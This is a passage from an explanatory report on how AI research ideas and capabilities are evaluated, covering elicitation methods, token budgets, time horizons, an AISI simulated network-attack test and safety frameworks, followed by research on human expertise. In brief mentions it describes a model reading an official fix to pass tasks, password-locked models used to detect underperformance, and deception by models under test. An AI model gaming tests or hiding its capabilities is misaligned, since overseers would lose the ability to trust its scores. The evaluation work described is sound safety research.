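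The task itself may encourage that habit. The prompt includes several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which comes close to asking for a connection. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other wordings, but including a small set of papers in every prompt could still encourage a model to combine them. The human authors could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of reading. A narrow range doesn't mean the individual ideas are bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones on how precisely they identified a problem.

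*IdeaTaste* tested whether models propose what researchers go on to do. Agents could search papers published up to the end of 2025, and Zhong and colleagues compared the agents' proposals with papers from January to August 2026. *Citation matching* measures how much the reference lists of the proposals and papers overlap. For *idea matching*, a model compares each paper with the most similar proposals on five points, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, with more weight on points that rarely match.

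The agents reached about 26 percent of the human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, which is itself low. For papers on machine learning systems, it was 20.8 percent for citations and 13.6 percent for ideas. The human papers had an advantage because their authors could react to events in 2026 that the agents couldn't see.

Neither more context nor more proposals helped much. Giving agents a map of the field, with its most common tasks and methods, produced the lowest citation matching of the four setups in 19 of 24 comparisons. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals brought small gains that levelled off well below the human level. The agents often chose the same problems as researchers but rarely the same approaches. None of the six models was among the strongest available when the study appeared, so stronger models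 may do better.

The shortfall may not reflect a lack of research taste, which is how Zhong and colleagues describe it. Published papers are what researchers chose, finished and got accepted, which isn't always what was most worth doing. A proposal that matches no paper could be a bad idea or a good one that nobody has tried, and one that matches may just be obvious. Matching more human ideas didn't always bring higher ratings in the study. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, 22.5 out of 100 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was among the models that matched the fewest, got the highest overall rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. It scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution.

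Zhong and colleagues tested the possibility of overlooked ideas by having eleven reviewers score 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for those that did, but their overall ratings were almost the same, at 37.9 and 39.2. This is some evidence that the unmatched ideas were weaker, but reviewers may also doubt an approach because it is unfamiliar, much as raters prefer typical text. The reviewers also labelled 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, so the review was hardly blind. The execution study is another reason to put less trust in reviewers' guesses about whether an idea will work.

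The human papers scored 70.7 for expected success, but they had an unfair advantage because ideas that fail usually don't become papers. Si and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024 using proposals that researchers had not yet tried, and reviewers expected the AI and human ideas to work about equally well.

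## How evaluators set, report and correct for effort

How much effort an evaluator should put into eliciting a model's capabilities depends on the question being asked. A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails wants to know how it responds to ordinary prompts. A government assessing whether a model could help someone break into a bank needs to know what a determined attacker could get it to do. The difference can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as multiplying their training compute by five to twenty.

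### Tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another

Careful evaluators keep the tasks they use for tuning, the *development set*, separate from the *test set* that produces the score, as in automatic prompt search. People do most of the searching in an evaluation, and they adjust the tools and scaffold as well as the prompt, but they can overfit to the development set just as an automatic search can.

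AISI's protocol adds some steps before tuning begins. Researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyze the results and run a small pilot study. They also check for leaked test answers and for differences between the two sets that would stop an improvement from carrying over. AISI asks researchers to record both the methods that worked and those that didn't, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Outside readers also need this record, because they should be more suspicious of a result from the best of thirty scaffolds than of one from the only scaffold tried.

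The evaluators then give the model a basic setup, which for an agent includes a command line, room to write out its reasoning and a way to manage a long history. If they can train the model, they also give it some training in following instructions and using tools. A new model that follows instructions worse than its predecessor probably has a setup problem, and testing it in that state would waste time.

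### Reading the failures

Next, the evaluators read the transcripts of failed runs on the development set, because many failures have little to do with ability. The scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions. The model may have refused on ethical grounds, waited for a human to approve its plan, or submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. These failures are *spurious*, and a small change to the software, the prompt or the training fixes them on nearly any task. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Other failures involve *trade-offs*. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry will cause mistakes elsewhere.

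Evaluators try to fix all of these failures on the development set. If new kinds of failure keep turning up, they can reasonably stop after removing the spurious failures and addressing the five most important other causes. On the test set, they leave real failures uncorrected, but they may still correct a spurious failure by fixing the bug and rerunning the task, by patching the bad step and letting the model continue, or by counting the run as a success.

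This leaves a lot to the evaluators' judgment. They can check whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake keeps recurring in the same direction. Someone can correct a model's habit of assuming tasks are easier than they are, but if the model errs in both directions, it is just bad at judging difficulty. These rules are informed guesses based on experience with testing agents.

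Correcting for spurious failures can also inflate the score. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and the evaluators wrongly decide that a fifth of its failures were spurious. Rerunning those tasks raises the score from 50 to 55 percent on average, and counting them as successes raises it to 60 percent.

Successes can be spurious too. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, tended to read the official fix in a project's history, which anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed. But evaluators testing for dangerous abilities usually demand more evidence to discard a success than to discard a failure. They look for a clear bug or a model quoting a published solution word for word, for instance, not just a surprisingly high score. This uneven standard is deliberate, because a developer who wants a low score can always find something suspicious about a high one. However, it biases the final score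 upward.

Some results suggest that the elicitation went wrong, such as a model failing easy tasks while solving hard ones, or scoring 0, 9 and 1 out of 10 on three runs of the same task. A development score far above the test score suggests that the evaluators tuned the scaffold to particular tasks. Evaluators can also check the whole procedure by testing whether it recovers an ability they know a password-locked model has.

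At the end of an evaluation, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Another team might still find a big improvement within a week by trying a hundred ideas, so the best check is to hire such a team and ask it to beat the score. Any improvement it makes directly measures part of the remaining elicitation gap, which is stronger evidence than the first team's own judgment of how thorough it was.

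### What five million tokens means

Fixing the budget sounds simple, but evaluators count tokens in different ways. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent the same scaffold, ten hours and 5 million tokens. It weighted the tokens roughly by what they cost:

weighted tokens = new input + 2 × output + 0.1 × cached input

*Cached* input is text the provider has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long history. Suppose an agent reads 1 million new tokens, writes 1 million and rereads 20 million from the cache. The run used 5 million tokens by this formula, but 22 million by the method of McFadyen and colleagues, who counted all input, output and reasoning tokens equally. A reader who sees "5 million tokens" in both studies could easily but mistakenly think that the agents had the same allowance.

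The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* could check their remaining time and tokens. They could also call their own model for help, which counted against their budget, but they couldn't call other models, so that later agents wouldn't look better just because there were more models to call. A drawback of a fixed time limit is that scores depend partly on how fast the provider's computers are.

### How a cap shortens the time horizon

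Budgets matter most for a popular measure of progress, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Evaluators give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve, usually of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b ln t)))

where t is the time a skilled person needs, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. Setting the probability to 80 percent gives the 80 percent horizon:

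ln t₈₀ = (a − ln 4) / b

AISI timed experts on over a third of its cybersecurity tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

A token cap shortens the horizon because long tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, plotted the fewest tokens that any tested model had needed for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The points roughly follow a power law:

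tokens needed = c × tᵅ

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. Either way, a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated network attacks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

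The true exponent could be higher than the fitted one. A task appears on the plot only if some model solved it, so the tasks that need the most tokens are the most likely to be missing. AISI also gives round figures that don't fit its exponent very well: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by only 60, not the roughly 1,000 that these figures imply.

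Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the fitted trend for models released over the past year about 60 percent steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated with the lower cap that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60 percent steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

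The direction of this effect is convincing, but the 14-hour figure is shaky. When AISI described its cybersecurity tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is probably an extrapolation beyond the longest task. AISI had also found that without the 2.5-million cap, models succeeded so often that horizons became "impossible to calculate". If a model almost never fails, the data can't show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and b could take almost any value. The later analysis got an answer by using a *penalised* fit, which pulls such estimates towards moderate values. The choice of penalty may have strongly influenced the result.

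The lower figure is also awkward because Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each. At least for this model, the cap didn't prevent success on the longest tasks. A model can solve the longest tasks and still have a short 80 percent horizon if it fails enough of the shorter ones, but then the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether the model will fail it. AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has few human timings for the longest ones.

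Multiplying the cap by 20 multiplied the horizon by about seven. If the cap were the only limit, the horizon should have grown by a factor of between 20 and about 70, depending on α. Something other than the cap must therefore account for much of what stopped these models.

AISI can fairly keep the low cap, because running every model under the same tight limit makes the results comparable over time and leaves enough failures to fit a curve. The result is still a useful index of progress, provided nobody reads "2 hours" as the longest job the model can do.

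### A network with no planted way in

AISI's latest hacking test shows especially clearly why evaluators need to state their conditions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

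GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95 percent confidence that its success rate was above about 78 percent. That rate applies to the model under a particular set of conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists in full.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. This is the right choice for measuring what the models can do, and it also matches the conditions for an attacker who steals a model or gets past its safeguards. The results don't show what help a member of the public would get. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the released one has tighter safeguards.

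The network had automated defenses but no security team monitoring it and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. They might have struggled to, because a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to notice.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately next time. The error also matters for OpenAI's safety rating, because one criterion for the top level, "Critical", is that a model can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results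 support the rating, but the extra access means the models may have skipped part of such an attack.

Other conditions probably made the task harder. For instance, the models had no internet access, so they couldn't download anything they lacked. The small network could have made the task harder, because it offered fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

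Newspapers and websites can undo this care by emphasizing one run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The article gives the median, 15.4 hours and $168, further down. As Thesis9 points out, some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent building the network, although building a test is a different task from passing it.

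### What companies and the EU require

The large AI companies publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out the dangerous abilities in a model that would require the company to add stronger safeguards. If a company tests carelessly, its models can score below these thresholds without the company breaking any other promise, so the rules on elicitation matter as much as the thresholds.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The 2025 version of the framework calls for testing a variant of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds then available. Its most important rule on elicitation, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is to treat any single round as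 a lower bound on the model's capability.

The same framework combines "Scalable Evaluations", which need few resources and which OpenAI can run often, with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives". This is sensible because companies now update their models frequently. But if OpenAI uses the Scalable Evaluations to decide when to run a Deep Dive, poor elicitation in those evaluations could mean that it never runs one.

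In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the levels that required stronger ones. The policy called for testers to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use, and at a minimum to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse.

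How far below a safety threshold a model must score depends on the elicitation gap. Suppose a company set its threshold at an 8-hour cybersecurity horizon. A model that scored 2 hours would seem to have a fourfold safety margin. But AISI estimates that the same frontier would reach 14 hours with a larger token budget, well over the threshold.

Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has a large section on risk reports that includes provisions for publication and outside review. A good reviewer can ask whether the testers tried an obvious scaffold or stopped too early, which is difficult to write into a rule in advance. The reviewer needs enough access and time to find out.

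Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the level of danger. The first version, from 2024, said the company would try to equip models with suitable scaffolding, so that the tests would also cover systems that other people might build with the model. The company aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The gap between the two levels has to cover the progress made between tests plus any capabilities the testers failed to elicit.

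The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about elicitation. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to guard against under-elicitation and deception by the model. The Code mentions test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as methods. Testers must match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and the tools and scaffolds that the company expects ordinary customers to use. They are also supposed to get enough compute for long runs and repeats.

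OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four areas of risk as the code: cyber offense; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, built on the companies' own frameworks, as the AI Act did.

The EU code doesn't name a token budget or a number of prompts, which is probably wise because any figure chosen in 2025 would look tiny by now. But two companies could give their models very different budgets and both call their testing state of the art, so a regulator would need to see the test conditions to compare them. The code requires a few randomly chosen transcripts from each relevant evaluation. These would reveal a scaffold that regularly cuts off instructions, but could easily miss a rarer fault.

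### Reporting a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a *capability curve* instead of a single score. The curve plots a model's score against the test-time compute it was allowed. They also recommend comparing models at the same budgets and describing every choice about feedback, resubmission and parallel attempts.

A curve needs fewer runs than it might seem. Let sᵢ be the best score that attempt i ever reaches, and κᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The score at any budget B is then

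score(B) = average over attempts of (sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ B, otherwise 0)

One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget. The scores at small budgets may be too low, though, if the models plan around the budget they have. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring, while an agent with only 5 million would go straight for an answer.

The curve also shows whether the score is still rising at the largest budget, in which case it is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

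slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They counted a curve as nearly flat if its slope was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, that threshold corresponds to one or two late successes out of 500 attempts. On FrontierMath, where they had only 12 tasks, a single late success gives a slope of more than five points. The plots are a good reason to run longer tests, but whether a curve is classed as "flat" or "still rising" depends too much on luck to be strong evidence about any one model.

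An average curve can also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Someone who depends on one of those tasks would want per-task results too.

Cost is the most obvious objection. AISI concedes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", and it is trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs. It also wants to define a *minimum informative budget*, the point at which more compute no longer enables a model to solve new tasks. But compute isn't always the main expense. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000, which must be far less than AISI spent building the network over five months.

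Testing several prompts takes more compute because each prompt needs its own runs. Testing five prompts on 100 tasks, with five attempts at each, takes 2,500 runs, which could use 25 billion tokens at 10 million tokens per run. Evaluators can use less compute by comparing the prompts on a small token budget and running only the best one or two for longer. They will sometimes discard a prompt that would have done well on a long run, but readers will still get some idea of how much the wording matters.

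Matched budgets are hard to define because the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts with two models. A typical success on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Equal token budgets suit studies of how well models use long attempts. Equal spending is more useful to a buyer, or to anyone estimating what a criminal could afford.

Fair comparison also conflicts with full elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every model and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Tuning a scaffold for each model would bring out more capability, but then a model could score higher because its testers had worked on its scaffold for an extra month. Evaluators can reasonably use a shared scaffold to track progress and the best scaffold they can build to test whether a model is dangerous. They should report how much work went into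 the second scaffold along with its score.

Some people will object that a score from dozens of attempts with a finely tuned scaffold overstates what most users will get, since they type a question once, with the safeguards on, and take the first answer. Elicitation research has focused mostly on misuse and has sometimes neglected this problem. Plotting scores against effort helps if the curve starts at low enough effort, because the left end shows what people can get for little money, including attackers on small budgets. The curve still leaves out the effects of safeguards and clumsy prompts, which have to be measured in a separate test of the released product, preferably with questions that real users have asked.

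## How sustained effort produces human expert insight

People also get better results when they put in more work, but much of the work behind an expert's insight happens before the expert sees the problem. A mathematician who thinks of the answer on a walk may have spent months on the question and twenty years learning the field. Psychologists have studied this work over whole careers and in sessions of a few minutes. Nearly all the evidence about careers is correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign people to ten years of practice.

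### Ten years of preparation

In 1973, Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation. They estimated that a grandmaster knows roughly 50,000 patterns of pieces, comparable to the number of words an adult knows. A grandmaster who seems to see a good move at once is partly recognising patterns learned years earlier.

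Hayes (1990), in *Cognitive Processes in Creativity*, describes a similar study of 76 composers. He worked out when each began to study music seriously, and counted a work as notable if at least five different recordings of it were available. The composers wrote more than 500 notable works, but only three of these came before the tenth year of study, all in years eight and nine. A group of 131 painters took about six years to produce notable work. Wishbow studied 66 poets and found that none wrote a notable poem in their first five years and 55 wrote none in their first ten.

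*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) cites figures from Hayes on how long composers took to write their first outstanding work. Those who started before the age of six took 16.5 years, while those who started after ten took 21.5 years. This counts against the idea that the delay is mainly due to composers starting as small children and needing time to grow up, since late starters would then have been faster. In chess, late starters were faster. Players who learned the rules after the age of 11 took 11.7 years to become international masters, compared with 16.5 years for those who learned earlier.

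Ten years is therefore a rough minimum that applies to some fields. These studies also include only people who succeeded. They show that famous composers nearly always prepared for a long time, but not how often long preparation leads to a famous work.

### How much practice explains

Years of experience are a crude measure of work, since many people stop improving at a job long before they reach their limit. Ericsson and colleagues mention typesetters with about ten years of experience who improved by 58 to 97 percent over 20 weeks after they were offered a bonus. They argue that experts improve mainly through *deliberate practice*, which means repeating activities designed to raise performance and getting feedback. A baseball batter sees perhaps 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but can face several hundred in a practice session of the same length and work on one weakness.

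To test the idea, Ericsson and colleagues asked 30 violin students in West Berlin to estimate how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year of their lives. Teachers had identified ten of them as the best students and ten as good ones, and the other ten were training to be music teachers. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the future teachers for about 4,600. The researchers concluded that practice could largely account for the differences in performance, without any important role for innate ability.

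Malcolm Gladwell later turned this result into the popular "10,000-hour rule". Ericsson rejected the rule. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), he and Harwell estimated that winning an international piano competition takes around 25,000 hours of practice.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies covering 11,135 participants. The average correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that a linear relationship with practice accounts for, about 12 percent. That share was 26 percent in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sports, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. The figure for professions came from only 321 people, far too few to conclude that practice makes no difference to scientists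 or surgeons. The researchers published a corrigendum in 2018, and later reviews give the overall figure as 14 percent.

The result also depended on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20 percent of the variation when people recalled their hours in an interview, but 5 percent when a diary or computer recorded them. Successful people may remember practicing more than they actually did. But the studies with records may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that memory caused the gap.

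Ericsson and Harwell replied that the analysis had included many activities that weren't deliberate practice. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* makes a related objection, that the participants included middle school students and insurance agents as well as experts. Using stricter criteria, Ericsson and Harwell kept 14 of the 88 studies and found that practice explained 29 percent of the variation. They then corrected for measurement error, which makes an observed correlation r too low. The standard correction is

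corrected r = r / √(reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure)

where a reliability of 1 means a measure has no random error. With r = 0.54 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.78, and practice explains 61 percent. But Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at up to 0.8 or more. With 0.8 for both measures, the result is 46 percent. Practice designed by a teacher also predicted performance no better than practice people designed for themselves, to a statistically significant degree, although Ericsson's theory says it should.

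These percentages don't measure how necessary practice is. If every violinist had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though they couldn't have learned to play without it. Some of the correlation could also come from skill leading to more practice, since people tend to give up things they do badly and keep practising things they do well.

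The violin study has only partly replicated. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated it with 39 students in Cleveland, this time with interviewers who didn't know which group each student belonged to. The table shows the average hours of solitary practice by age 18.

| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
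| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

Both of the stronger Cleveland groups had practised far more than the less accomplished one. The best violinists had practised less than the good ones, but the difference was not significant in such a small sample. One of the best had practised fewer than 4,000 hours, while one of the good ones had practised more than 21,000.

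Early specialisation may matter less at the very top. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and composers. World-class adults had typically practised less in their own discipline, and more in others when young, than people who performed just below that level. They had also improved more slowly at first.

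This comparison can be misleading because it includes only people who reached a very high level. If either early drilling or unusual talent can get someone that far, those who got there with little drilling must have had more talent. Practice and achievement could then be negatively related within the elite even if practice helped everyone. Güllich and colleagues also report that international-level junior and senior athletes are nearly 90 percent different people. But 18 percent of the juniors reached international level as adults, which must be a far higher share than among young athletes in general.

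### Staying with a problem

Within a single session, the first ideas tend to be the most ordinary. Christensen, Guilford and Wilson reported in 1957 that people's answers to open-ended questions became less common as they kept working. Psychologists call this the *serial order effect*. A person asked for uses of an everyday object first remembers the familiar ones, then has to think of the object differently to find more.

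In 2012, Beaty and Silvia studied the effect by giving 133 young adults ten minutes to think of unusual uses for an object. Later ideas were more creative on average, but the increase was smaller for people who scored higher on intelligence tests, because their early ideas were already fairly original. Beaty and Silvia took this as evidence that the effect comes from deliberate control of thought, such as dropping an obvious line of ideas for another, and not only from people running out of common answers to recall.

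Some of the effect follows from how researchers score originality. If they count rare answers as original, and each person can give a common answer only once, later answers will be rarer whether or not anyone is thinking better. Ratings by judges avoid part of this problem. Ideas usually come more slowly as a session goes on, so an extra minute may produce better ideas but fewer of them.

People seem not to expect the improvement. In experiments published in 2020, Lucas and Nordgren asked participants to predict how creative they would be throughout a session. Participants expected their creativity to decline, but it stayed level or rose. Lucas and Nordgren call this mistake the *creative cliff illusion*. It could lead people to stop too early, although stopping is sensible if they have an idea that is good enough.

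These experiments are very different from scientific discovery. Hayes cites a 1981 review by Mansfield and Busse that found essentially no evidence that tests of this kind predict creative work in science. People doing creative work also spend much of their persistence on improving one idea, which brainstorming tasks don't measure. Dylan Thomas, for example, said that almost any poem took him fifty to a hundred revisions.

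### Taking a break

The best-known account of a sudden insight comes from a 1908 lecture by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist. He worked for an hour or two every day and tried many combinations, but got nowhere. After a sleepless night he found that one class of these functions did exist. He then left for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, and checked the result when he got home.

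Poincaré believed that his mind had kept working on the problem unconsciously, but he said such work was useful only if conscious work came before and after it. His insight on the bus depended on functions he had already constructed at his desk. He was describing these events more than 25 years later.

In 1926, Graham Wallas made *incubation*, or progress on a problem during a break from it, one of the standard stages of creative thought. Hayes reread the testimony Wallas had relied on and found many cases in which people worked from beginning to end without a pause. So even if breaks help, creative work doesn't always need them.

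Experiments give better evidence than memoirs about whether breaks help people solve problems. A typical experiment gives two groups the same problem and the same total working time, but interrupts one group with another activity. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 such studies and found that breaks improved performance by an average of about 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break would do better than about 63 percent of those who didn't. On tasks that asked for many different ideas, the improvement was about 0.65 standard deviations, and the corresponding figure is 74 percent. Breaks helped less on word puzzles and visual puzzles with a single answer.

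Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand, which fits Poincaré's account. They helped less when people spent them on mentally demanding tasks. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest. These comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because studies with long preparation may have differed from the others in other ways too.

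Breaks could help people solve problems even if the mind doesn't work on them unconsciously. People may forget a wrong approach, recover from tiredness or notice a useful clue. They may also keep thinking about the problem when they are supposed to be doing something else, which an experimenter can't easily rule out. In a large 2015 replication, Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no evidence for the stronger claim that distraction immediately after reading about a complex choice leads to better decisions than careful thought.

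### Many attempts and few successes

Even well-prepared people produce a lot of work that nobody remembers. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that a creator's successes depend mainly on how much they produce. In its simplest form, his *equal-odds rule* is

expected number of hits = p × number of works

where p is the chance that any one work succeeds. If p is 2 percent, a composer who writes 50 works can expect one hit, and a composer who writes 500 can expect ten, along with 490 works that are not hits. The rule also says that p stays about the same throughout a career, so a person's most productive years should contain the most hits and the most failures.

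The tendency of prolific creators to have more hits is weak support for the rule. Hits are part of total output, so the two numbers will usually rise together. Success can also increase output, because a scientist with an early discovery gets money, students and time. To test the rule, researchers have to check whether the proportion of hits changes. An average over many careers can hide such changes by mixing people who improved with people who declined.

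The rule that each work has a constant chance of success fits poorly with the early careers of Hayes's composers. Fewer than 1 percent of their notable works came from their first ten years of study. If the rule held, they would have written almost nothing in those years, but Mozart wrote dozens of pieces in his. The chance may be steadier once a composer is trained. Simonton (2000), in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, compared the success of 911 operas by 59 composers with several measures of the composers' experience. He concluded that experience mattered but that its benefits didn't simply add up, since too much work in one genre could hold composers back and work in other genres could help them.

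Large records of scientific publishing partly support the rule. Sinatra, Barabási and colleagues reported in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper was about equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last, so it is more likely to fall in a period when they publish more. But scientists differed in how well their papers did on average, and this difference was fairly stable over a career. Someone with a low average can't expect to match a stronger scientist just by writing as many papers. Citations also measure attention, which is different from insight.

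Producing more helps only if someone can find the good work among the rest. Creators do some of this sorting themselves by abandoning weak ideas before anyone sees them, so even a complete list of their publications omits many failures. Colleagues, critics and later generations discard much of what remains. Histories of discovery focus on people whose approach worked, but others may have prepared as long, persisted as stubbornly and taken as many breaks without solving anything.

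### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example because so many people failed to prove it. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that he had a proof, but nobody has found it. In 1847, Gabriel Lamé announced a proof that depended on a false assumption about how certain numbers break into factors. When the Wolfskehl Prize offered a large reward in 1908, 621 attempted proofs arrived in the first year, and all were wrong.

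Andrew Wiles came across the problem as a ten-year-old in Cambridge. He later trained as a mathematician and specialised in *elliptic curves*, a family of equations that at the time had no known connection with Fermat's problem. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested one. If some numbers did satisfy Fermat's equation, they could be used to construct the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ)

This curve would be so strange that it ought to violate the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which linked every elliptic curve of a certain type to a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. Jean-Pierre Serre made the argument more precise, and Ken Ribet completed it in 1986. From then on, a proof of enough of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

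Wiles heard about Ribet's result that summer and dropped his unrelated research. He worked on the conjecture for seven years, mostly in secret. For a long time he tried to use Iwasawa theory, a set of methods he knew from his doctoral work, but he couldn't make it work. In 1991 he learned of a newer method by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach and began extending it. A remark in a paper by Barry Mazur then helped him handle a group of curves that his argument had not covered. In June 1993 he announced a proof in a series of lectures in Cambridge.

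The proof had a gap. Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague checking the manuscript, asked about a step that relied on the extended Kolyvagin–Flach method, and Wiles found he couldn't justify it. He tried to repair it for months, and in early 1994 brought in his former student Richard Taylor. By September, Wiles was close to giving up. He went back to the method once more to understand exactly why it failed, and saw that the reason it failed was what he needed to make his abandoned Iwasawa approach work. The corrected proof appeared in 1995, together with a paper by Taylor and Wiles that supplied the missing step.

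The insight was as sudden as Poincaré's, but it came at his desk while he was examining a failed argument, rather than during a break. It reused about three years of work that had looked like a dead end. Without those years he would probably not have recognised what the failure meant, although this is his own account and cannot be tested.

The proof took more effort than Wiles's seven years of concentrated work, or eight with the repair. He had already spent more than a decade on elliptic curves and related subjects, and he relied on results by Frey, Serre, Ribet, Mazur, Kolyvagin, Flach and many others, most of whom had not been trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

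## How large machine searches compare with expert human work

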